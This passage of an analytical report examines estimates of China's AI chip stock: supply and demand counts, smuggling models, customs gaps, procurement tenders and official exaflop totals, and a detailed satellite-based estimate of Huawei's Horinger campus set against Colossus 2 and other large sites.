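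More than a third of the total is in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent access to chips they could not legally import. US rules generally allow these rentals. Only about 1.8 million H100e would therefore be in China, and that is the national figure to compare with satellite estimates of Chinese sites.

Corvino's estimate, published in ChinaTalk a day later, starts from demand. Corvino adds up the computing that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need, and gets 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so meeting this demand takes 431,000 H100e of hardware. Training takes another 128,000, based on an estimated 298 million H100e-hours of training a year and the assumption that each training chip is in use for four months at 80% load, or 2,336 hours.

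The sum is about 558,000 H100e. Corvino scales this up to a final figure of 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of all Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, newly installed or in reserve.

The match at 2.8 million provides little extra confidence because the 20% comes from conversations and a commonly suggested range. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million, so the method could agree with many supply counts. Most of the inputs to the two estimates differ, and the estimates were reportedly not compared until both were finished.

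Dividing by 20% also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes hardware that is idle between requests or training runs. At a given moment, 237,000 are serving users and about 34,000 are training models (298 million hours spread over the year), or 271,000 in all. If that is 20% of the total, China has about 1.4 million H100e, half of the published figure. Corvino acknowledges that he could also have missed some uses, which would raise the estimate.

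The supply count also depends on Epoch AI, which is the source of its Huawei figures (more than three-quarters of the domestic category) and many of its figures for legal imports. If Epoch AI is wrong about the 910C, ChinaTalk's count will be off in the same direction. Official Chinese totals in exaflops come from elsewhere but have their own problems.

### What customs records miss

Every shipment has a customs code, value, origin and destination, but the codes are too broad for trade statistics alone to give a reliable count of imported AI chips. Nvidia's AI servers fall under one code for computers, and its separate accelerator cards fall under another for computer parts. Tom's Hardware notes that the codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in the relevant category rose by 366% in March 2025, about two months before new US export controls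 were due to take effect. The data do not show whether buyers were rushing to import AI servers before the deadline, or where the goods went next.

Trade records show a chip inside a finished server only if the paperwork names it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records for restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The real trade is almost certainly hundreds of times larger, and C4ADS says its findings understate the volume.

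Trade data can also miss re-exports, because a server can enter Malaysia legally and then leave under another description. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia's inspectors found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. Import records helped reveal that these chips were missing but don't show where they went, and Epoch AI says that none of them may have reached China.

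Comparing both countries' records of the same trade is more informative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Chinese figure is plausibly more complete, because selling the restricted chips is not illegal in China, so importers there have less to hide.

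At ordinary server prices, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 90,000 to 160,000 H100e, depending on whether the servers contained H100s or B200s. Some of the difference between the import and export records may have a legitimate explanation, though. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. A Malaysian-made server that traveled to China through Singapore could therefore appear in only one set of records even if everyone followed the rules.

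### Estimates of smuggling

Customs data cannot settle how many chips are smuggled, so estimators model smuggling from news reports and court cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the starting point. It estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000.

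The calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers, so that number is fairly well known. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about sales per seller, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Later estimates build on this one:

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
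|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips for 2024 as 140,000 H100e. But Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third of them were older, weaker A100s, and by Epoch AI's conversion their estimate comes to only about 103,000 H100e. When US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, that single case raised ChinaTalk's model estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

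Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts with the public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that, and most of the allegations have not been proven in court. Epoch AI discounts them for errors and then scales up for undetected cases. It assumes that investigators and journalists catch between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is 530,000 H100e. The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as Grunewald and Fist did, and gives 700,000 H100e.

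The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the intervals from the two separate models, which start at 180,000 and 230,000. The difference arises because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, so a very low draw from one was usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. If one of the models is wrong, averaging does not make the result more certain, and the low end should probably be closer to 200,000.

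At the ratios above, 660,000 H100e of smuggled Nvidia chips would need roughly 500 to 600 MW of IT power, about three times what Horinger has now. A single site using that much power would be hard to miss. But one seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 B200s need only about half a megawatt.

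## Tenders, official notices and press reports

A national count of chips does not show which buildings the chips went to. To find out for Chinese sites, analysts search documents that operators and local governments publish for other purposes. None of these is as useful as an American air-quality permit, which lists a site's generators, but together they can give a site's owner, size, opening date and sometimes its chips.

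### What the documents contain

| Document | Stage of the project | What it usually gives |
|---|---|---|
| Investment approval | Before construction | Owner, location, floor area, cost, planned racks or servers |
| Energy review | Before construction | Expected energy use per year, planned PUE |
| Grid approval | Before or during construction | Voltage and transformer capacity |
| Procurement tender | Often during construction | Number and type of chips or servers, delivery date |
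| Award notice | After the bidding | Supplier, quantity, price |
| Completion filing | After the building work | Which building, and when |
| Company brochure | Any time | Power per rack, total racks, sometimes total chips |

The energy review comes closest to giving a facility's power. A planned use of 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, means an average facility power of 100 MW, and the peak is higher. Some documents give the energy in tons of standard coal instead. One kilowatt-hour equals 0.123 kg of coal by heat content, but about 0.3 kg if officials count the coal that a power plant burns to produce it. A plan for 100,000 tons a year could mean an average of 93 MW or 38 MW, depending on which conversion officials used.

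Tenders are better evidence about chips, because buyers have to tell bidders what to supply. A firm owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu province, for example, asked for 48 servers containing 384 Nvidia H200 chips, with delivery by the end of the year. For a *New York Times* investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips. Some of the organizations it found were on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, for supporting China's military modernization. Others were large state-affiliated universities and research labs.

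An award notice adds the supplier and the price. In November 2026 the listed company Dahua announced that a subsidiary had won 4,096 of the 20,480 AI cards in a tender by China Mobile, the largest state telecom operator. The price was about 2.63 billion yuan, with delivery in 30 days. But *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) points out that the parties had not yet signed a contract. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. At that rate all 20,480 cards would need about 31 MW, less than one building at Horinger.

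State-owned companies publish tenders, but private companies can buy without doing so. Telecom operators accounted for more than half of China's large data center tenders in the first seven months of 2026, according to a TechNode report that Sean cites. ByteDance, the largest tenant, would hardly appear in a search of tenders, so they are a poor guide to who has the most chips.

Completion notices help estimate when a data center opens. The local government's "completion acceptance filing" for one Horinger building dates from around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI assumed that this marked the end of structural work, since satellite images from August had shown little left to do. It then allowed three months for installing servers, which gave an opening date of around 22 December.

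Brochures are the weakest of these documents because many describe a product line rather than a particular site. One Huawei brochure offers prefabricated AI halls with 50, 70 or 132 kW per rack. A hall with 1,000 racks could therefore need 50, 70 or 132 MW, and the analyst would need another source to learn which version the customer bought.

### Bloomberg's investigation of western China

*China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (Bloomberg News, 2025) shows how much an outsider can learn from approvals and tenders alone. It reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in 39 data centers in the country's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. The chips were H100s and H200s, which US rules barred from China without a license, and the US government had granted none.

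The reporters worked from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that local governments approved the projects in the fourth quarter of 2024. Its headline is wrong, because the companies had secured approvals, not chips.

About 70% of the planned computing capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was for a single state-owned compound in Yiwu County, in eastern Xinjiang. The energy company Nyocor planned 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting with 250. The 39 projects together would need more than 14,000 servers, Tom's Hardware reported, and these would cost billions of dollars on the black market. None of the documents showed where the companies would get the servers.

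James Mayger, one of the reporters, visited the town. In Ha, Lin and Mayger's *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), a Bloomberg podcast, he describes it as very hard to reach. Bloomberg confirmed that crews were building a data center outside the town, and a large solar power tower was already standing. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored Bloomberg's interview requests, turned them down, or agreed and then canceled. Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so.

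US officials had more doubts about the supply of chips than about the construction in Xinjiang. None of the people familiar with American smuggling investigations had known about the construction. They believed banned chips were in China, but knew of no illicit network that could obtain more than 100,000 of them and send them to one place. Two senior Biden administration officials thought China had about 25,000. One of them said that number "would not be terribly concerning", according to *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, an article on Investing.com.

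The estimate of 25,000 now looks much too low. It is near the bottom of the range that Grunewald and Fist gave for 2024 alone, and Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025. So the total supply was probably large enough for the Xinjiang plans. The officials' other objection is stronger, because sellers who take orders for a few hundred chips at a time would struggle to supply one compound with 80,500.

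Some companies may never have expected to get H100s. Naming the best-known chip in an application is an easy way to make a project look serious, and the operator could install weaker chips later. Tom's Hardware instead takes the documents as a sign that the projects needed the capabilities of the H100 and H200.

No public evidence seems to have emerged since then that the chips arrived. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so all 80,500 chips would give the Yiwu compound about 80,500 H100e, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs in 2026, reviewed several leading candidates in depth, and concluded that only two of those were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Neither is in Xinjiang, so either the compound never filled up or their search missed it. A filled compound would need around 100 MW of IT power, so a recent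 high-resolution photograph of its cooling equipment would be strong evidence either way.

Chinese policy now also conflicts with the original plan. According to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, new guidelines require any data center with government support to use only Chinese chips, and to replace foreign ones in unfinished projects. A state-owned compound would presumably fall under that rule. The region is still growing as a computing hub. China Services Info's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub*, a Chinese state-media article from May 2026, reports that a computing company in Hami, the prefecture that includes Yiwu, has operating costs more than 40% below those in eastern China. Some halls in the area are therefore probably running, but outsiders haven't identified their chips.

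### Z.ai's gigawatt

On 20 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had finished building a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips, and that part of it was already on. Bloomberg cited one person familiar with the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The same person said that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) describes the site more vaguely as "1GW-class".

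This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's November finding. The larger of the two sites that may exceed Horinger, VNET's campus in Ulanqab, has 221 MW of IT power. A gigawatt of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 would be about 710 MW of IT power, more than three times as much.

Designed capacity probably explains most of the gap. Horinger has about 113,000 Huawei chips on 170 MW. At the same ratio, 710 MW would take about 475,000 chips, nearly a third of the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Other Chinese designers could supply some of them, but one AI developer is very unlikely to have got that many. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs only about 15 MW, so even several such clusters would leave most of a gigawatt site empty.

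Other large Chinese projects show similar gaps between what runs today and what someone has planned:

| Site | Running now (IT power) | Projected from construction | Largest plan reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 700 MW in late 2027 | Part of a 10 GW program through 2036 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 351 MW in early 2028 | Up to 50 buildings |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | None | Partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 | About 1 GW |
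| Z.ai | Part of the site | Unknown | About 1 GW |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI. The DeepSeek dates come from The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which repeats Bloomberg's reporting. DeepSeek's reported plan for at least 160,000 Huawei chips would use between 240 and 280 MW, depending on the model. That is between a third and two-fifths of what a 1 GW site could hold. The gigawatt and chip figures can both be right, but a newspaper that prints only the gigawatt figure makes the site sound about three times as big as the chip order suggests.

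Epoch AI may also have missed Z.ai's site. Cottier and Bye's claim covers only the sites they reviewed, and TechNode's notice gives no location to check by satellite. When Epoch AI's database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Epoch AI also includes a planned data center only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. Press reports aren't limited this way, so they will list more Chinese gigawatt sites than Epoch AI does even if every report is accurate.

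### China's exaflops

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power". Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, said on 21 April 2026 that it had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations per second.

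The meaning of a computing total depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 manages about 2 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) with 8-bit numbers, about 1 with 16-bit numbers, and only 0.034 with the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations use. China's official AI totals are in the 16-bit format (FP16). The National Data Bureau labeled its July 2026 total that way, according to *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*.

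The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the 1,882 exaflops with China's total on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. That total is less than a six-thousandth as much, or about 0.3 exaflops. But the Top500 measures speed with 64-bit numbers, so the two figures are in different units. If all of China's AI computing came from H100s, the difference in number format alone would account for a factor of about 29. For Nvidia's H20, the factor would be about 150, because that chip is especially slow at 64-bit work.

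The remaining factor, about 200 for H100s, arises because the Top500 lists only systems whose owners choose to run its test and submit the result. Companies that rent out AI chips have little reason to do so, and Chinese supercomputer centers have submitted few of their best machines in recent years. The "dark" computing is therefore mostly ordinary commercial hardware that was never submitted.

Chip counts offer a more useful comparison. At 16-bit precision, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100s. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s. That is close to ChinaTalk's supply count of 1.8 million H100e in China. The two figures may agree partly by chance, because officials could be counting old accelerators that ChinaTalk ignores and leaving out smuggled ones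 that it includes.

The growth of the official total is harder to believe. According to Sinolytics, the total was 788 exaflops in June 2025, so it doubled in six months. That would take the equivalent of about 800,000 extra H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced at most 600,000 H100e in all of 2025. Imports and smaller Chinese designers could fill part of the difference, but officials probably also started counting machines they had left out before. The totals also come from different agencies. The ministry announced the figure for March 2026, while the data bureau published the ones for December and July.

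Older Chinese totals also differ in scope. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, put the country's total computing power at 135 exaflops. That figure included ordinary servers as well as AI machines, but not personal computers or phones.

Local figures have the same problem with number formats. According to Chinese government statements, a data center in Xinjiang has 24,000 petaflops of computing capacity, which Tom's Hardware equates with about 12,000 H100s. That conversion uses the H100's 8-bit speed. If local officials count in 16-bit numbers, as the national agencies do, the equivalent is about 24,000 H100s, but neither conversion shows which chips the data center contains.

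### Why the figures mislead

Local officials compete for investors, and large projects help them do so. Officials in Xinjiang have offered a 20% discount on electricity, along with financial and housing incentives for AI specialists. Companies also promote themselves, in China and elsewhere. Khazna, for example, made a premature announcement about its steel structures at Ajman.

Subsidies in some provinces give operators a reason to present their sites as large and their chips as domestic. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to 50% for large facilities that use Chinese chips, according to Sinolytics. Future documents are therefore less likely to name Nvidia chips as openly as the Xinjiang approvals did, even where the chips are present. Publicity has probably had the same effect, because buyers now know that foreign researchers read their tenders.

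Secrecy mostly leads to underestimates, because totals leave out unannounced sites, but counting planned projects as built leads to large overestimates. The research firm CINNO tracked AI computing projects worth 728.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. By value, only 13.6% had been delivered or were running, Sean reports, and 71.6% were still at the planning or preparation stage. Counting all the projects would overstate the value of those delivered or running by a factor of about seven.

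The gap is smaller for data centers as a whole. Everlyn and colleagues count 24 GW built, about 20 GW in projects with delivery dates, and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Adding all three gives about 74 GW, roughly three times the capacity that has been built.

Finally, a finished building can stand idle while it waits for grid power. Industry sources told the newspaper *Shanghai Securities News* that a hall takes four to five months to build, while approval for its substation takes about 18 months. A company that applied for the substation on the day it broke ground could therefore have a finished hall without grid power for a year. Everlyn and colleagues, however, describe China as largely free of power constraints. Both accounts may be right, since a country can have plenty of electricity while individual sites wait for a connection.

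Sean also cites figures in which China's computing capacity grew by 146% while power use grew by 35%. Idle chips could explain the gap, but so could new chips that do more work per watt. If the power figure covers all data centers, older sites that hardly changed would also lower the overall growth rate.

Reports of empty Chinese data centers also tend to lump AI data centers together with buildings that rent small amounts of space to many customers. Everlyn and colleagues trace the high vacancy rates to the industry's history of renting space this way, and they find a shortage of AI capacity at the same time. Applying a national vacancy rate to a new hall full of AI servers would therefore probably underestimate the number of chips. A local rate is better where one exists. The new Horinger building, due in 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 AI cards, and Epoch AI multiplies that by the 76%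 occupancy reported for the surrounding district to get 76,000.

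## One Chinese site worked through: Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area of Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, has three zones spread over almost 5 km. Crews started clearing all three in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and satellite images show that they demolished villages to make room. Cottier and Bye used satellite images, Huawei's documents, a local government notice and sales figures for Huawei's chips to estimate that the campus now has 81,000 H100e in operation.

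### Which buildings to count

The West, South and North zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, so size doesn't help identify the AI halls, but the cooling equipment on the roofs differs a lot. In photographs from 18 August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and several small air-cooled chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Two buildings in the South zone have far more cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because its roofs have too little cooling for dense AI servers.

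The equipment in the North zone had not changed for at least six months, so the buildings there are probably not just waiting for a delivery. An estimate of the campus's capacity based on floor area would have counted them as AI halls.

That leaves four buildings that look finished and have dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. According to Huawei's documentation, the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are designed mainly for training and running large models. This is good evidence that much of the campus is for AI, but the documentation doesn't give the share. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a mix of users. Their chip count is too high if some racks in the four buildings hold ordinary cloud servers.

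### From 286 MW to 170 MW

The cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings. With a cooling overhead of 1.08 to 1.16, the equipment can remove roughly 310 to 330 MW of heat. The roofs have both cooling towers and chillers, so the model uses a separate formula for each type and adds the results. The total is right if both types can run at full load together, but too high if the chillers are there to take over when the towers might freeze.

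Epoch AI then multiplies the 286 MW by an occupancy rate of about 76%, which gives 216 MW. Its general formula omits this step and converts IT power directly to chips, as if every rack were full.

The reported 76% rack occupancy covers the whole Horinger New Area, and Huawei's neighbors there are not AI companies. Baxtel's *Huawei*, a page in a commercial directory of data centers, lists six sites of the Agricultural Bank of China and one of the Bank of China within half a mile. A bank may build for decades of growth and leave racks empty for years, while Huawei has good reason to fill its AI halls quickly. But a hall that opened in August may still be filling up. A rack also counts as occupied whether it is full or nearly empty, so the share of power in use may differ from 76%.

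The last step is to subtract whatever is not operating yet. The building figures below are differences between the cumulative totals that Epoch AI publishes.

| Building | Zone | IT power after the 76% | H100e | Treated as running from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | 42 MW | 19,000 | 11 June 2025 | Colored ghosts on some tower fans; vapor in March 2026 |
| 4 | South | 45 MW | 22,000 | 12 May 2026 | Colored ghosts; cars parked in front |
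| 5 | South | 83 MW | 40,000 | 18 August 2026 | Colored ghosts |
| 2 | West | 46 MW | 23,000 | 22 December 2026 | Completion notice plus three months |

Buildings 1, 4 and 5 add up to 170 MW. Epoch AI dated Building 2 only from the local government's completion notice.

The images from 5 March 2026 are the most useful for telling the buildings apart. Building 1 appeared to have vapor over some of its towers, while Building 4 had none and still had a crane above it. A missing plume is usually weak evidence that a tower is idle, but the two buildings were a few kilometers apart in the same weather, so the vapor at Building 1 suggests that a working tower could produce a visible plume that day.

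Building 5 matters most to the estimate, but the evidence that it is running is the weakest. It has almost twice the power of any other building and about half of the campus's 81,000 H100e, but the evidence consists of a finished exterior and colored ghosts in one set of photographs. Fans also turn during testing. At Meta's Eagle Mountain site in Utah, where ghosts appeared on a few fans and the ground was still unfinished, Epoch AI assumed that testing was under way and allowed another 90 days. The same wait at Horinger would mean Building 5 opened in mid-November. Without it, the campus had 41,000 H100e on 87 MW.

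Epoch AI revised its estimate for Horinger down from 117,000 H100e in September to 81,000 in November. The earlier figure comes from a 4 September copy of its dataset on Globaia (2026), a website that maps data centers. That copy lists four running buildings, 242 MW and 154,747 Ascend 910C chips. About three-quarters of the drop came from Epoch AI deciding that Building 2 wasn't running yet, and the rest from lower estimates for the other buildings.

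The September version assumed that a building opens three months after its structure is complete, so it had Building 4 running from July 2025 and Building 2 from February 2026. Epoch AI moved both dates back by more than ten months after looking for signs of operation. This is the best evidence so far on how well a fixed fit-out time works in China, and the assumption was badly off for two of the four buildings.

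### From 170 MW to 113,000 chips

Huawei makes its own chips, so the only question is which generation of Ascend each building received. Cottier and Bye assume four months between the sale of a chip and its first use. Building 1 opened in June 2025, so its chips would date from around February, when Huawei was selling both the 910B and the newer 910C. Cottier and Bye assign Building 1 mostly 910Cs and some 910Bs, and the other buildings only 910Cs. They estimate a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs.

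Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives about 1.5 kW per chip. The calculation is cleaner for the September dataset, which contains only 910Cs, and gives 1,562 W per chip. Dividing that by 1.74, Epoch AI's factor for the rest of the computing equipment, gives about 900 W for the chip itself.

The weak part of this estimate is the factor of 1.74, which comes from an Nvidia rack. SemiAnalysis describes Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 910Cs, as a design for a country with plenty of power. Huawei gave up some power density and connected more chips with optical links, which use electricity, so the true factor could well be higher than Nvidia's. If it were 2.0, the same 170 MW would power 13% fewer chips.

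Another test is whether Huawei has made enough chips for Horinger. Its customers had bought about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and with a four-month lag before use, those would have been running by August. Cottier and Bye put Horinger's share of these chips at 11%, though the rounded figures give closer to 12%. That is believable for one of Huawei's main campuses.

The test would catch only a large mistake. At the top of the 90% interval, 141,000 H100e, the campus would have about 186,000 910Cs, or a fifth of all those sold, which is still possible. The sales total is also in dispute. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, but this doesn't confirm Epoch AI's total, which relies on SemiAnalysis's work. Bloomberg's figure for the same year was about 300,000. If that is right, the total falls to around 550,000, and Horinger's share under the central estimate rises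 to 19%.

### What moves the answer most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of Epoch AI's calculation alone.

| Change | H100e |
|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 81,000 |
| Every rack is full | 107,000 |
| Half the racks are full | 53,000 |
| The cooling model is too low by a factor of 1.4 | 113,000 |
| The cooling model is too high by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 |
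| Building 2 is already running | 104,000 |
| Building 5 is not running | 41,000 |
| The chips are Nvidia H20s | 32,000 |
| The chips are Nvidia B200s | About 200,000 |

Chip type affects the capacity estimate far more than any other factor. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has 169 MW of IT power in the September dataset, about the same as Horinger, but Epoch AI estimates its capacity at only 32,000 H100e because it assumes the site is full of H20s. Huawei is very unlikely to have filled Horinger, its own showcase, with a competitor's chips. Confusing 910Bs with 910Cs would change the estimate little, because the 910C is about twice as fast and draws roughly twice the power.

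The chip type is more or less settled, so cooling capacity is the largest remaining uncertainty. The factor of 1.4 in the table is Epoch AI's own error range, but an unusual operating point could make the error larger. Occupancy is the next largest uncertainty. Full racks would raise the estimate by 32%, while empty racks could lower it by any amount.

The published interval, 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, is lopsided in the same direction. The top is 1.7 times the central estimate, and the bottom is less than half the central estimate. The top would require every rack to be full and the cooling capacity to be about a third higher than the model's. Half-empty racks and a cooling model that is too high by a factor of 1.5 would give the bottom. Both combinations are plausible, so the interval looks about right, given how much the estimate moved between September and November.

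### The comparison with Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye calculate that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. They used Epoch AI's August figure of 1,112,000 H100e for Colossus 2. This figure is firmer than any for Horinger, because SpaceX disclosed its chips in the prospectus for its share sale. The filing lists about 110,000 "GB200 processors", 110,000 GB300s, and at least 220,000 more GB300s.

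A "GB200" can mean one chip or a pair, but the filing also gives the power for the first 110,000 as about 210 MW, or 1.9 kW each. If each were a pair of B200s, each chip would get at most 0.95 kW, less than the 1.2 kW it can draw. So SpaceX must be counting single chips, and 440,000 chips at about 2.5 H100e each come to 1.1 million H100e.

The comparison is already out of date, and the gap has widened. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November. Epoch AI now lists it at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, about 18 times Horinger's estimate.

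| Horinger's capacity | Colossus 2 in August (1,112,000 H100e) | Colossus 2 now (1,475,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 H100e | 31 times as large | 41 times |
| 81,000 H100e | 14 times | 18 times |
| 141,000 H100e | 8 times | 10 times |

With the current figures, Colossus 2 has somewhere between 10 and 41 times Horinger's capacity, so quoting only "14 times" or "18 times" overstates the precision. Cottier and Bye's statement that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity is false at the top of Horinger's interval if we use the August figure for Colossus 2, since 141,000 is about 13% of 1,112,000. With the newer figure, the statement just holds.

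Horinger clearly has less computing capacity than Colossus 2. Even if all four buildings were running, every rack were full of Nvidia B200s, and the cooling model's estimate were too low by a factor of two, the campus would have about 690,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger's planned growth doesn't close the gap either. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e there in early 2028, compared with 1,824,000 at Colossus 2 in early 2027.

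We can learn little about the two countries' total capacity by comparing one site from each, since a country can have many mid-sized data centers and no giant ones.

### Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu

Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and the evidence for each has different gaps.

The first is VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates at 221 MW and 123,000 H100e. The chips belong to VNET's tenant, possibly ByteDance, and Epoch AI infers that they are 910Cs from which chips were available at the time. VNET has described the campus as oriented toward large language models, which supports calling it an AI site but doesn't identify the chips. If the tenant installed H20s instead, as Epoch AI assumes Alibaba did at Zhangbei, the campus would have about 42,000 H100e.

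The Ulanqab campus appears to have 50% more computing capacity than Horinger, but most of that difference comes from the assumptions. Epoch AI's entry for Ulanqab mentions no occupancy discount. Epoch AI also estimates 557 H100e per megawatt there, compared with about 485 in the Horinger buildings that hold only 910Cs, although the chip is supposedly the same. The ratio is about 1.15, close to the 1.14 that Epoch AI uses for computing equipment outside the AI servers, so perhaps only one of the calculations includes that overhead. With Horinger's power per chip, Ulanqab would have 107,000 H100e. With Horinger's occupancy rate as well, it would have about 81,000, the same as Horinger.

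The opening dates at Ulanqab are also weaker. Epoch AI has the first building running from July 2025 and three more by December 2025. It got each date by adding three months to the end of structural work, the same rule that gave a wrong date at Horinger. A year later the buildings are probably running, but the dates still affect which chips they could have opened with. If Huawei sold 653,000 910Cs evenly over 2025, it would have sold only about 380,000 by the end of July, not counting any sold in 2024. Ulanqab would need about 162,000 of those, roughly four in ten, to open on schedule with 910Cs throughout. Either the buildings filled up later than Epoch AI thinks or some of the racks hold other chips.

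It would be harder to confirm from above that this campus is running, because Epoch AI's record mentions chillers there, not cooling towers. Chillers produce no plume, and their fans are too small for ghosts to show up well. Winter photographs might help. A December 2025 image of Zhangbei seems to show snow in the fan openings of some chillers. Warm exhaust would have melted it, so those units were probably off while others ran. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of Ulanqab is from 6 May 2026. One more building then had all its chillers and needed only a roof, so the 221 MW figure may soon be too low.

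The chips are easier to identify at Huawei's other site, in Wuhu in eastern China, than at Ulanqab. DIGITIMES Asia's *Huawei debuts 'nuclear-grade' AI supernode, but power-hungry design puts cooling to test* reported in April 2025 that the CloudMatrix 384 was going into large-scale use there, so an analyst can assume the site uses 910C chips without inferring the chip model from the opening date.

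At Wuhu, it is hard to tell which buildings are Huawei's. The company shares the hub with China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, according to Chang and Li's *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate*. A photograph shows the cooling on every roof but not who leases the building, and telecom operators also buy Huawei's chips. An estimate that attributed the whole hub to Huawei could be far too high. Wuhu's summers are also much hotter than Inner Mongolia's, so the same chillers would support fewer computers.

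Epoch AI expects Building 6, the next building at Horinger, to open in February 2028. It based that date on the average of two construction times. A similar building at Wuhu took an estimated 550 days to become fully operational, and Horinger's earlier buildings took about two years from the start of the shell.

The three sites together are harder to reconcile with Huawei's sales figures than Horinger alone. If Wuhu has about as many chips as Horinger, the three need about 370,000 910Cs. That is about 40% of Epoch AI's total, which is a lot for three sites but possible. With Bloomberg's lower figure for 2025, the share would be about two-thirds, which is hard to believe. So either Bloomberg's figure is too low or at least one of the sites, most likely Ulanqab, has fewer 910Cs than Epoch AI thinks.

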